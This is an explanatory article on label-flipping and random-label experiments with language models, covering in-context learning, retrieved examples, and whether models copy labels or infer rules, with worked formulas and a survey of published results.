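# Label-flipping tests: do language models reason from retrieved examples or copy their labels?

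## What is a label-flipping test, and what is it meant to find out?

A label-flipping test is an experiment on a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. The experimenter gives the model a case to decide, along with a few past cases and their recorded answers. The experimenter then changes the recorded answers, leaves every other word in place, and checks whether the model's decisions change too. The test is meant to find out how the past cases affect those decisions. The model may work out from them how such cases should be decided, it may repeat the recorded answers, or the past cases may make no difference, and all three can lead to the same decisions before the answers are changed.

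### In-context learning and retrieved examples

In-context learning means doing a task from examples in the prompt. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, stay fixed, whereas ordinary machine learning adjusts them. One prompt in *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) lists "Subpar acting" with the sentiment Negative and "Beautiful film" with the sentiment Positive, then "Amazing" with a blank for the model to fill in. An input together with its label is called an example, or a demonstration in many papers, and the new input, here "Amazing", is the query.

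According to *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), a network given example pairs can often infer the rule behind them and apply it to the new input. But a model that already links "amazing" to praise from its training doesn't need a rule from the prompt, and might well give the same answer if someone swapped the two labels in the examples.

Early experiments mostly used random samples of labelled data as examples. Many working systems instead search a store for cases that resemble the query. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, fetched only the examples closest to the query because some of their tasks had more than fifty possible labels, too many to illustrate in one prompt. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe the same step in agents,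 which are language models that carry out tasks in some environment. The agent stores each task with a record of what it did, and when a new task arrives, it adds the most similar records to the prompt.

The search usually takes one of two forms. Keyword search, most often with a formula called BM25, scores a stored case by the words it shares with the query. In the version that *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) sets out, a rare shared word counts for more than a common one, repetitions of a word add less and less, and long texts pay a penalty for their length. Embedding search uses a separate neural network to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and ranks the cases by cosine similarity:

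sim(q, x) = (q · x) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖)

This score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) notes that embeddings catch synonyms and related topics that word matching misses, though they may require more computation. Neither score measures whether two cases share the features that determine their labels.

A retrieved case and its verdict can serve as an analogy for a new case. The psychologist Gentner, in *Analogical Reasoning, Psychology of*, defines analogical reasoning as using what one knows about one case to infer something new about another. Cognitive scientists divide this process into stages, including retrieval, which finds the past case, mapping, which matches its parts to those of the new case, and inference, which carries over something the new case lacks. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, treats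 inference as a product of mapping and adds an evaluation stage, because the inference may not fit the new case. Authors list different stages, but Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, report that all include retrieval and mapping. In a language-model system, the search program has already done the retrieval, but the model may or may not do any mapping before it applies the past verdict to the new case. Mapping is often necessary because search relies largely on surface resemblance. People have the same weakness. In one study that Gentner reports, 70% of participants drew on a fitting film plot when it resembled their scenario on the surface, compared with only 30% when it did not.

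### One prompt, five sets of labels

In this example, an invented shop refunds unused goods within 30 days of purchase. The prompt does not state this rule. It contains three retrieved cases, in the order below, followed by the query.

| | Correct | Flipped | Random (one draw) | Shuffled (one draw) | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: blue kettle, unused, returned after 12 days | APPROVE | DENY | APPROVE | DENY | FOO |
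| Case 2: toaster, unused, returned after 45 days | DENY | APPROVE | APPROVE | APPROVE | BAR |
| Case 3: desk lamp, unused, returned after 20 days | APPROVE | DENY | DENY | APPROVE | FOO |
| Query: blue kettle, unused, returned after 60 days (right answer) | DENY | DENY | DENY | DENY | BAR |

The model sees the query without the right answer, which only the experimenter has. Min, Lyu and colleagues separate four things that examples supply in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022): the mapping from inputs to labels, the kind of text used as inputs, the set of possible labels, and the format of an input followed by a label. All five versions keep the kind of text and the format, but they differ in how they treat the mapping and the label set.

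Flipping labels keeps the same set of labels and a consistent rule, but it reverses the rule, so the examples' labels no longer match the true answers. It also swaps the label counts, so two approvals and one denial become one approval and two denials. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei and Zhou, 2023) explains that the experimenter still scores the model against the true answer, so a model that follows the reversed rule loses marks. Flipping is the same as making every label wrong when there are two labels, but not when there are three or more, because wrong labels then need not follow any rule.

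Random labels keep the label set but break the rule linking cases to labels, though some labels may stay correct by chance. Min and colleagues drew each label independently from the allowed set, with equal probability. With only two labels, each case has a one-in-two chance of keeping its correct verdict, and all three cases stay correct in one draw out of eight on average. The balance of approvals and denials can also change.

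Shuffling the labels keeps that balance and changes only which label goes with which case. In a small prompt, it may change very little. With one DENY among three cases, a third of all shuffles put the DENY back where it started and change nothing. If the three retrieved cases all share a verdict, as close neighbours often will, no shuffle can change anything. The draw in the table also happens to fit a rule of its own (refuse quick returns, pay slow ones), which can easily happen with only three cases. Such accidents are much rarer with the sixteen examples Min and colleagues used by default, or the roughly 110 that Milios and colleagues could fit into a prompt for some tasks.

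Arbitrary labels, by contrast, keep every pairing but replace the label words with ones unrelated to the task. A model can no longer rely on the ordinary meanings of APPROVE and DENY, and has to infer from the prompt that late returns go with BAR. Wei and Zhou used labels such as foo and bar, while Milios and colleagues used "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on. This setup is easy to confuse with a condition in which Min and colleagues replaced the labels with random English words but also paired those words with the inputs at random, which removes both the meaning and the rule.

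### Four ways to reach an answer

The simplest way for a model to answer is from its prior, which is what it would answer from its training and the query alone. Text about shops is plentiful, and most of it would suggest DENY for a kettle returned after 60 days, whatever labels the three cases carry. Examples can still help a model that works this way, because they show it which task it faces. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls this task recognition and contrasts it with task learning, where the model picks up a mapping from inputs to labels that its training did not contain.

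Label copying means repeating the label of one or more examples, and there are two kinds. In one kind, the model ignores the content of the cases and repeats either the most common label or the last one. Zhao and colleagues found both habits in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and showed that the habit of repeating the last label could override the other. After three positive film reviews followed by one negative, a small version of the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

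The other sort of copying takes the label of the example most similar to the query. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, put an example identical to the query into the prompt and counted how often the model repeated its label. GPT-J, an open model of the period, did so 90.8% of the time when the label was correct and 73.9% when it was wrong. The gap suggests that the prior still had some influence. Copying of this sort can be reasonable, since a clerk who finds the same request already decided will usually follow that decision. It can go wrong when the most similar example differs from the query in something that matters, as with the kettle returned after 12 days.

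In the correct column of the table, every kind of copying gives APPROVE, which is wrong. In the shuffled column, copying the most common or latest label still gives APPROVE, but copying the other kettle's label gives DENY. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to models that translate or write database queries, where a "label" is a whole sentence or piece of code. The researchers placed a paraphrase of the test input among the examples, shuffled the labels so that every example had the wrong one, and checked which label the output resembled. Output close to an unrelated example's label counted as blind copying. Output close to the label now beside the paraphrase counted as genuine use of the context, although the model is still copying a label, just from a more relevant example.

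Rule learning means inferring from the examples how inputs map to labels and applying that mapping to the query. If returns after 12 and 20 days were approved and one after 45 days was denied, a return after 60 days should get DENY. With the labels flipped, the same procedure yields APPROVE. Tests without labels can also distinguish learning a rule from repeating what was seen. *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from demonstrations, includes 13 computer tasks that agents attempted after watching a video, first in the situation they had seen and then in a fresh instance. The weaker models' success rate fell from 84.6% in the first to 46.2% in the second, while frontier agents stayed above 85% in both. This shows that the stronger systems of 2026 can learn rules from examples, but not that they do so with any given set of past cases.

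Case comparison works from particular cases without necessarily stating a rule and, unlike label copying, uses the differences between them. The query matches the case of the kettle returned after 12 days, except that the return came 48 days later, and the toaster case suggests that late returns are denied. So the answer is DENY, even though the nearest case has the opposite label. Gentner describes how people who have lined up two cases tend to notice differences between the parts that play the same role in each.

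These last two routes are hard to tell apart. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) contrasts rule-based with exemplar-based generalisation, and reports that networks trained from scratch on synthetic data generalised from examples in the prompt in an exemplar-based way, unless their training specifically required rules. But "exemplar-based" covers both carefully comparing cases and simply copying the nearest label, which a label-flipping test is mainly meant to distinguish.

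Flipped labels also make it unclear which answer a model should give when it compares cases, because sound reasoning can lead to either one. If the model relies only on the recorded verdicts to work out whether lateness counts for or against a refund, the flipped verdicts support APPROVE. If it already assumes that lateness counts against a refund, it could reason that a shop that refused a refund on a kettle after 12 days will surely refuse one after 60, and answer DENY.

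Accuracy with correct labels doesn't show whether a model is reasoning from the retrieved examples or copying their labels, because copying works well when the search is good. Milios and colleagues ran a program that only found the most similar stored example and returned its label. On a set of bank customers' questions with 77 categories, it was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 92.1% for their best language model with retrieved examples. Copying and reasoning give the same answer on most queries, unlike the kettle query, where the nearest example's label is the wrong answer. Experimenters therefore change the labels so that the two methods give different answers.

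### What depends on the answer

Any store of past decisions contains mistakes. A model that answers from its prior will ignore them, but it will also gain little from the store. A model that learns a rule from many cases may still answer correctly despite a single bad record, but if a mistake runs through the whole store, the model will learn it as the rule. A model that copies the verdict from the most similar past case will repeat each mistake whenever a query is similar enough.

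Xiong and colleagues found something similar in agents. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the new output closely resembled the stored output. This alone is weak evidence of copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct outputs. Their comparison of storage policies is stronger evidence. An agent that answers questions about hospital records scored 16.9% with a fixed memory of 100 records. It scored 13.0% when it stored everything it did, including mistakes, and 38.9% when it stored only outputs that matched the known correct answer. In a driving agent, keeping the same retrieved cases but replacing their outputs with correct ones immediately improved performance.

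Deleting a faulty rule from an agent's memory store may not be enough to get rid of it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out that an agent that acts on a faulty rule leaves records of those actions, and can derive the rule again from them after the rule is deleted. Their evidence is an association between earlier and later faulty rules, which suggests this loop but does not prove it.

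Copying also affects the reasons a system gives. A customer who is refused, or an auditor who reviews the refusal, will normally look to the stated reason for the cause. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in refund decisions, changing only the verdicts on three past cases could turn a denial into an approval, with a new reason why the customer's complaint was valid. Someone reading that reason would think the complaint led to the approval, even though the complaint was the same when the refund was denied.

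## What does a fall in accuracy under flipped labels show?

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 queries correctly when its examples carry their correct labels, and only 20 after the experimenter flips those labels. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the labels must have influenced the output. The model may have inferred the reversed rule and applied it, but repeating the label of a similar example would produce the same fall.

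### What each way of answering predicts

The size of the fall depends on which labels count as correct. Wei and Zhou scored answers against the original labels, as in the example above. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) scored them against the flipped labels in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. Under that scoring, a model that reversed all its answers would stay at 80%. On a two-label task, the two scores add up to 100% because every valid answer matches either the original label or the flipped one.

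In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters eight flipped examples of review sentiment. Its answers then matched the true label 47.4% of the time and the flipped label 52.6%. The paper also defines a "semantic override rate", the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. This rate was exactly zero, which Krishna Kumar took as evidence that small models cannot learn reversed meanings. But no answer can match both a label and its opposite, so the rate would be zero for any model, including one that followed the flip perfectly.

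With three or more labels, an answer can match neither the true label nor the flipped one. On a three-label task (does one sentence imply another, contradict it, or neither?), the same Llama model matched the true label 58.9% of the time and the flipped label 27.0%. The remaining 14% or so of its answers matched neither. A two-label task hides such errors because every wrong answer matches the flipped label.

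The next table gives predictions for a two-label task in which the experimenter flips the label of every example. The letters p, c, r and m stand for how often the prior, label copying, rule learning and case comparison give the right answer when the labels are correct. The predictions, and the formula and worked example that follow, are original derivations from the definitions, not published results.

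| Way of answering | Effect of the flip | Score against the original answers | Score against the flipped answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | No answer changes | Stays at p | 1 − p |
| Label copying | Every answer reverses | Goes from c to 1 − c | c |
| Rule learning | Every answer reverses | Goes from r to 1 − r | r |
| Case comparison, accepting the recorded verdicts | Every answer reverses | Goes from m to 1 − m | m |
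| Case comparison, judging the verdicts by background knowledge | No answer changes | Stays at m | 1 − m |

The row for copying assumes that the model copies from the same example before and after the flip, which it will if it chooses the example by position or similarity. A model that copies the most common label also reverses its answers, unless there is a tie. The row for rule learning assumes, optimistically, that a reversed rule is as easy to learn as the original. Kossen and colleagues found that models could learn flipped labels to some extent, but made much less certain predictions than with the original labels, even when the prompt held as many examples as would fit. The accuracy of a real rule learner will therefore often fall less than the table predicts.

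### Why copying and rule learning produce the same fall

Wei and Zhou take accuracy below 50% as a sign that a model has learned the mapping in the examples and overridden its prior. Contradictory examples might instead confuse a model into guessing, which gives 50% on a two-label task. The Llama model's 47.4% on sentiment could come from guessing, or from following the flip about half the time. Accuracy of 20% is too low to come from guessing, but copying the examples' labels could produce it.

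A single model may also use several of these routes. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) looks inside transformers, the type of network behind current language models, after training them on algebra problems. They copied answers from the prompt, but they also used other methods, such as working out from several facts which element leaves the others unchanged. So suppose that a model answers a share wp of the queries from its prior, a share wc by copying and a share wr by rule learning, and that these shares add up to one. Case comparison needs no term of its own, since under a flip it behaves either like rule learning or like the prior. Scored against the original answers:

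accuracy with correct labels = wp·p + wc·c + wr·r

accuracy with flipped labels = wp·p + wc·(1 − c) + wr·(1 − r)

The prior contributes the same amount to both, so it drops out of the difference:

fall = wc(2c − 1) + wr(2r − 1)

If copying and rule learning are equally accurate (c = r), the fall is (wc + wr)(2c − 1). An experimenter who knows c can work out wc + wr, the share of queries on which the labels determined the answer, but cannot tell from the fall how that share divides between copying and rule learning.

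Take 100 queries with retrieved cases. On 80 of them, the commonest label among the retrieved cases is the query's true label, and on the other 20 it is not. A pure copier of the commonest label gets 80 right. Flip the labels and it gets 20 right. A rule learner that is right 80% of the time also drops from 80 to 20, because the reversed rule spoils its 80 right answers and repairs its 20 wrong ones. If the prior is right 80% of the time too, and each route has the same accuracy on its share of the queries, mixtures of the three come out like this:

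| How the model answers | Right with correct labels | Right with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| All copying | 80 | 20 |
| All rule learning | 80 | 20 |
| Half copying, half rule learning | 80 | 20 |
| Half prior, half copying | 80 | 50 |
| Half prior, half rule learning | 80 | 50 |
| All prior | 80 | 80 |

The copier and the rule learner may answer different sets of 80 queries correctly. The totals don't show this difference, but an experiment that examines each query separately can use it to tell the two apart.

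Psychologists use a similar method to separate two mental processes. *Attention, memory and consciousness* describes the process-dissociation procedure, which Jacoby introduced in 1991. Participants do a memory task once with the two processes working together and once with them working against each other. As *Asking the right questions* explains, this gives two equations for two unknowns, so the researcher can solve for the contribution of each process. A label flip has much the same design. The prior and the labels agree before the flip and conflict after it, so the test is reasonably good at separating their effects. Copying and rule learning give the same answer both times, so the test doesn't separate them.

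An experimenter who knows p, c and r can in principle solve the two accuracy equations, as long as c and r differ and the prior does better or worse than chance. Removing the examples gives an estimate of p, and a simple program that copies labels gives an estimate of c. But nobody has a model that only learns rules, so r remains a guess. Even a correct guess may be of little use, because small errors in measured accuracy can greatly change the result. With p = 0.9, c = 0.8 and r = 0.85, an error of one percentage point in the accuracy with correct labels shifts the estimated share of copying by nearly 19 points. Wei and Zhou used only 100 queries per task, so chance alone can easily produce errors of several points.

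Arbitrary labels don't solve the problem either, because a model that copies labels can repeat BAR as easily as DENY. For this reason, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, object to treating success with such labels as evidence of learning a new task. They gave Llama-3-8B a made-up task in which a random mathematical rule assigned words to ten label words. The model's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when the prompt already contained the query and its label, so that it only had to look up the answer.

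Kossen and colleagues found contrary evidence using a task built from private messages between two of the paper's authors. Models had to identify which of the two had written each message. Nearly all the models beat chance, although the answers could not have been in their training data, so they must have learned something new from the labels. But a model could do this by finding the example message closest in style and repeating its label.

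Wang and colleagues' account also makes copying harder to distinguish from rule learning. In another experiment, a small network had to infer from the examples which features made two inputs alike before it could find a suitable label to repeat. This kind of copying includes some of the inference that people usually mean by learning a rule. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much inference can go into choosing an example before "copying" stops being a fair description.

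Still, models differ in whether they copy an example or apply a rule when the two give different answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested this with made-up words. One prompt states that "big" adds the ending -or to a word, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. It gives zud-or-um as the word for a single big thing, then asks for the word for many big wugs. Applying the definitions gives wug-or-nak, while copying the endings of the closest example gives wug-or-um. Of 17 open models, six strongly favoured the copied answer, eight strongly favoured the one that fits the definitions, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions. The prompt states its definitions outright, so the task tests whether a model applies a mapping, not whether it can infer one from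 labelled cases. But the results show that both kinds of model exist, so a fall in accuracy alone does not show which kind a model is.

People differ in a similar way. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* describes an experiment in which participants learned to classify invented words as animals or plants. Words ending in "k", such as "lonsink", were animals, and words ending in "t" were plants. The informative test items were words such as "lonsint". People who had learned the rule could classify it as a plant, while those who relied on its resemblance to remembered words tended to choose animal.

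### Two meanings of "reasoning from examples"

Even if copying were ruled out, whether a fall in accuracy counts as a success or a failure would depend on what "reasoning from examples" means. If it means finding the pattern in the examples and applying it, the model should follow a consistent flip, and its accuracy against the original answers should collapse. If it means reading the examples critically, the model should notice that the labels don't fit the facts and refuse to follow them, so its accuracy should hold up.

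Researchers use both standards. Kossen and colleagues compare models with an idealised learner, which should adopt any labelling, flipped or not, after enough examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) also treats it as a success when examples move a model away from its prior, but there the examples lead to the true answer, because the test pictures contradict common knowledge. *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters* (2025) instead counts a smaller fall in accuracy as better. In its tests, two or four of 16 examples carry a wrong label, to imitate the errors in real retrieval systems.

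The two standards conflict only when most or all of the labels are flipped. If four of 16 labels are wrong, the other 12 still support the original rule, so a good rule learner should resist the errors, just as a critical reader would.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, classified 94% of reviews correctly when a quarter of the example labels were wrong, but only 6% when all of them were. Its written reasoning shows that it could notice a problem in its input and still follow that input. With three quarters of the labels wrong, it considered whether someone had reversed them, then tried stranger rules, including one based on whether the number of e's in a review was even. In a related test, a passage claimed that the Arctic Circle crosses Norway at Oslo. The model wrote that the passage might be mistaken but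 still answered "Oslo", reasoning that the question was about the passage.

Whether a fall in accuracy under flipped labels shows poor reasoning depends on what the prompt asked for. The prompts in DeepSeek-R1's sentiment test contained only inputs and outputs, with no instructions, so the examples alone defined the task and following them was reasonable. Krishna Kumar's prompts told the model to classify the sentiment of each review, which makes a flipped label an error. Yao and colleagues told their models to decide each request by applying written criteria to the facts. A model that follows wrong verdicts under that instruction has failed the task, however skilfully it inferred the pattern behind them. Experimenters need to decide before running the test whether following flipped labels counts as correct, or almost any result can be interpreted as reasoning.

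### When accuracy does not fall

If accuracy does not fall, the result is just as ambiguous. The obvious explanation is that the model ignored the examples and answered from its prior. Running the same queries without examples partly tests this. If accuracy is the same with no examples, with correct labels and with flipped labels, the examples probably made little difference.

If examples help but flipping their labels does no harm, the model may be using them only for task recognition, to see which task it faces. Pan and colleagues define this as a condition on the model's probabilities:

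P(y | query, {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)}) = P(y | query, {x₁, …, x_K}, {y₁, …, y_K})

If a model makes the same predictions whether it has the examples as pairs or has the texts and labels as two separate collections, the pairing adds nothing. Even the smallest GPT-3 model that Pan and colleagues tested, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points with eight randomly labelled examples.

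This explanation is easy to apply too widely. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) reports that a model stayed accurate when only 75% of the example labels were correct, and suggests that it relied less on the pairing of inputs and labels than on other aspects of the examples. But a model that learned the rule from those pairs would also stay accurate with so few wrong labels. Only a test with most of the labels wrong could distinguish the two explanations.

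In approval decisions, the text of past cases can affect a model's decisions considerably even when the verdicts have little effect. Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash past cases that were variants of a different request under the same policy. Switching the verdicts from DENY to APPROVE raised approvals by only 9 points, and the margin of error around that estimate extended to zero. Changing the facts of the cases, with no verdicts shown, shifted approvals by 22 points. Someone who tested only the effect of switching verdicts might well have concluded that the model was ignoring the cases.

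A model may also read the labels and correct them. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, tested this by asking models to identify the emotions in a text that was also included among the examples with a label attached, so the models could easily have copied the label. When the label was random, the more capable models, such as GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, gave answers closer to the human annotators' labels than to the random one. Smaller models copied more. When the label was the annotators' own, the capable models reproduced it far more often than they would have arrived at it unaided, so they weren't simply ignoring the label. They seem to have accepted it only when it was plausible.

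This looks like the reverse of Wei and Zhou's finding that larger models follow flipped labels more readily than small ones, but the two can both be true. Wei and Zhou consistently flipped up to all of the labels, whereas Chochlakis and colleagues randomised the label of one text and left the other examples alone. A capable model might follow a consistent reversal and still reject an isolated mistake, much as DeepSeek-R1 did. The tasks, models and instructions also differed, so this remains a conjecture. Rejecting a label also doesn't prove careful reading. Chochlakis and colleagues attribute the effect to the model's prior, which a label can override only if the model already gives that label a fairly high probability.

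Accuracy can also stay level when the model copies every answer. In the formula, copying adds nothing to the fall when c = 0.5. For example, if the examples are chosen at random and the two labels are equally common, a model that repeats the last label is right half the time both before and after the flip, even though all its answers change. When c is below 0.5, flipping the labels improves accuracy.

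*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) describes something close to this in real models, which scored about the same with shuffled labels as with correct ones but often copied labels. One small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, repeated the label of its only example in 83% of its answers on an image task. Counting changed answers as well as correct ones can therefore detect copying that accuracy misses, though it still doesn't separate copying from rule learning. If each query takes the same route in both runs, the share of changed answers in a two-label task is wc + wr, whatever the values of c and r.

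Even the number of changed answers depends on which queries the experimenter chooses. In another of Yao and colleagues' tests, switching the verdicts changed the approval rate by −0.3 points among 44 requests that DeepSeek always denied without past cases, and by 13.1 points among 42 on which its verdicts had varied. A model can therefore seem unaffected by wrong labels on easy queries and still follow them on borderline ones. Kossen and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem with random labels, which often reduced the probability a model gave to the right answer but barely changed its accuracy.

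## What have label-corruption experiments found, and why do they seem to disagree?

In 2022, Min and colleagues gave language models examples with random labels, and nearly all the models lost between zero and five points. A year later, Wei, Zhou and colleagues flipped every label, and the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Random labels remove the rule from the examples, whereas flipped labels replace it with the opposite rule, and this difference accounts for most of the disagreement in the published results. Much of the rest comes from how many examples the prompts held and how the researchers scored the answers.

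None of these experiments used examples chosen for their similarity to the query, so the examples in a typical prompt had little in common with the query beyond the task.

### Random labels cost little in 2022

Min and colleagues report on 12 models because they count each of six models twice, once for each method of using it. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the query, while the channel method picks the label that makes the query's text most probable. The six models ranged from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They tested the models on 26 datasets, which included sentiment, paraphrase and multiple-choice tasks, but used only six of the datasets for GPT-3 and one other large model because resources were limited.

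Random labels lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated body of text hurt more, lowering scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups tested. Replacing the real label set with random English words lowered the direct method's scores by 5 to 16 points, but the channel method's by at most 2. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the models what kind of text and what answers to expect, which is called task recognition.

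In a follow-up, Min and colleagues made every label wrong. On two-label tasks this is the same as flipping the labels, and at least three of the five classification datasets they used have two labels. MetaICL, a version of the older model GPT-2 with extra training in learning from examples, kept 92% of the benefit of examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no examples. So in 2022 Min and colleagues had already run much of the test that Wei and colleagues ran later, using models of 6 billion parameters or fewer, and they found the same weak effect that Wei and colleagues found in small models.

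Some of the small drops in accuracy may reveal little about how models use labels. With the direct method, three of the six models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so worse examples could hardly lower their accuracy. Kossen and colleagues raise this point and also note that most of the prompts held only 16 examples, only GPT-3 had more than 20 billion parameters, and accuracy misses changes in a model's probabilities. In their own experiments, random labels hurt performance more as prompts grew longer and models grew larger.

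An average loss of 2.6 points can also hide large differences. Yoo and colleagues revisited the experiment in 2022 and measured how strongly performance depends on the share of correct labels. Kossen and colleagues report that Yoo's team found this dependence varied considerably across tasks and models.

### Flipped labels and model size

Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels, from none to all, on six two-label tasks, with 16 examples per label in each prompt. Small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and often did not drop below 50% even when every label was wrong, while large models' accuracy fell well below 50%. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale, which is a little surprising, since a larger model presumably has a stronger prior.

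The evidence that size matters is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Wei and colleagues count every GPT-3 model as small, including davinci, with about 175 billion parameters, because none of them fell far below 50% accuracy. If a model's response to the flip decides whether it counts as small, "small models don't follow flips" is partly true by definition. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, so its fall to 22.5% is weak evidence about the effect of scale. The best evidence comes from Google's PaLM models, which had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and shared the same training data and procedure.

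Training, as well as size, affects how a model responds to flipped labels. Flan-PaLM is PaLM with additional training on tasks phrased as instructions. It followed flipped labels less often than PaLM did, even though it was better at learning arbitrary labels. The additional training apparently strengthened both its prior and its ability to learn from examples.

A small model might fail to follow a flip because its prior is too strong, or because it is bad at learning any mapping from a prompt. Arbitrary labels such as foo and bar help separate these explanations because they remove the influence of the prior. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored around chance with arbitrary labels at 8 and 62 billion parameters, and well above chance at 540 billion. So at least on that task, the smaller models had trouble learning the mapping itself. On easier tasks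 such as sentiment, even small models beat chance with foo and bar, so a strong prior better explains why they fail to follow a flip on those tasks.

### Why random labels do less than a flip

If labels are assigned at random on a task with C possible labels, about 1/C of them stay correct. In a prompt with 16 examples, that is about eight correct labels on a two-label task and about four on a four-label task. The wrong labels scatter evenly over the alternatives, so no wrong rule gets more support than the right one. A complete flip makes every label wrong, and they all support the same wrong rule.

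A small calculation shows how much this matters. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published model of any system. Suppose that a learner considers only two rules for a two-label task, the usual one and its reverse, and starts out 1,000 to 1 in favour of the usual one. Suppose also that it treats each label as 70% reliable. Each label that fits the usual rule then multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each label that fits the reversed rule divides them by the same amount:

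odds after = 1,000 × (7/3)^(correct labels − wrong labels)

| Labels in the prompt | Correct minus wrong | Odds, usual rule to reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 16 correct | 16 | About 770 million to 1 |
| 16 random, half of them correct | 0 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 8 flipped | −8 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 16 flipped | −16 | 1 to 770 |
| 32 flipped | −32 | 1 to 600 million |

This learner uses every label, yet random labels hardly ever change its answers. It switches to the flipped rule only if at least 13 of the 16 labels are wrong, which happens in about one draw in a hundred. So a small drop in performance under random labels can't show that a model ignores the pairing of inputs and labels, though Min and colleagues drew roughly that conclusion. Their follow-up with all-wrong labels is better evidence for it. The table also suggests why the number of examples matters so much in flip tests. This learner's answers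 are close to chance after eight flipped examples and consistently follow the flipped labels after 32.

On a two-label task, a model that copies labels and is right 80% of the time with correct labels would drop to 20% when the labels are flipped, but only to 50% when they are random. Random labels therefore cause half as large a drop.

Pan and colleagues' distinction between recognising a task and learning one fits these results, since a model can still recognise a task when the labels are random. According to Kossen and colleagues, Pan and colleagues found an insignificant gap between random and correct labels in small models, while random labels affected larger models more. This matches what Wei and colleagues found with flipped labels. Models of all sizes can recognise a task from examples, and larger ones also learn from the labels.

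### What probabilities reveal

Kossen and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment with LLaMA and Falcon models on nine tasks, using every number of examples from none to as many as would fit in the prompt. They recorded the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label. With random labels, this fell by 0.51 for LLaMA-2 70B on film-review sentiment, which means the right label typically got about 60% of the probability it would have had with correct labels in the examples. It fell by 0.80 on news topics, to about 45% of the probability, but by only 0.04 on one paraphrase task, to about 96%.

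With random labels on film reviews, all four Falcon models gave the right label less probability, but only the 40-billion-parameter model lost much accuracy. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the random labels had little effect on the other three. LLaMA-2 70B, the most capable model in the study, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks.

Kossen and colleagues partly disagree with Wei and colleagues about flipped labels. The models that Kossen and colleagues tested learned the flip in part but stayed less certain. This uncertainty levelled off as the prompt filled up, so more examples of the same kind would probably not have removed it. They conclude that the prior has a permanent effect, and they reject Wei and colleagues' claim that large models can override it.

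Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "override". Wei and colleagues test whether most of a model's answers reverse, while Kossen and colleagues test whether the model becomes as confident in the new rule as it was in the old one. A model can easily pass the first test and fail the second. The two papers do conflict about small models, which Wei and colleagues describe as not changing their predictions at all. The small models tested by Kossen and colleagues responded more, which may be because they were newer or because the prompts were often longer.

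The invented learner in the table above would become certain of the reversed rule after a few dozen flipped examples, so it doesn't describe these models well. It also ignores the order of the examples. Kossen and colleagues gave models a run of correctly labelled examples followed by an equally long run of flipped ones, and then tried the opposite order. In both cases, the models leaned towards the rule that came last. This bias towards recent examples also complicates any experiment that flips only some of the labels.

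They also told the models that the labels were flipped. This helped when there were few examples, but the advantage disappeared as the number of examples grew. Arbitrary labels were easier to learn than flipped ones and harder than the original ones. It made no difference whether A or B stood for positive, as one would expect if the models had no prior about those letters.

Further training may overcome the prior. Symbol tuning, for example, trains a model on prompts whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so it must infer their meaning from the examples. Krishna Kumar recommends it, among other methods, for tasks whose labels don't have their ordinary meaning. But symbol tuning changes the model's weights, so success with it shows what a model can be taught rather than how an existing model uses the examples in a prompt.

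### Can small models follow a flip?

Two papers from late 2025 seem to contradict each other. In November, Krishna Kumar concluded that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot learn flipped labels from a handful of examples. In October, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, had reported that seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters all could. Three were transformers, two were state-space models (which read a text by updating a running summary of it), and two were hybrids of both designs.

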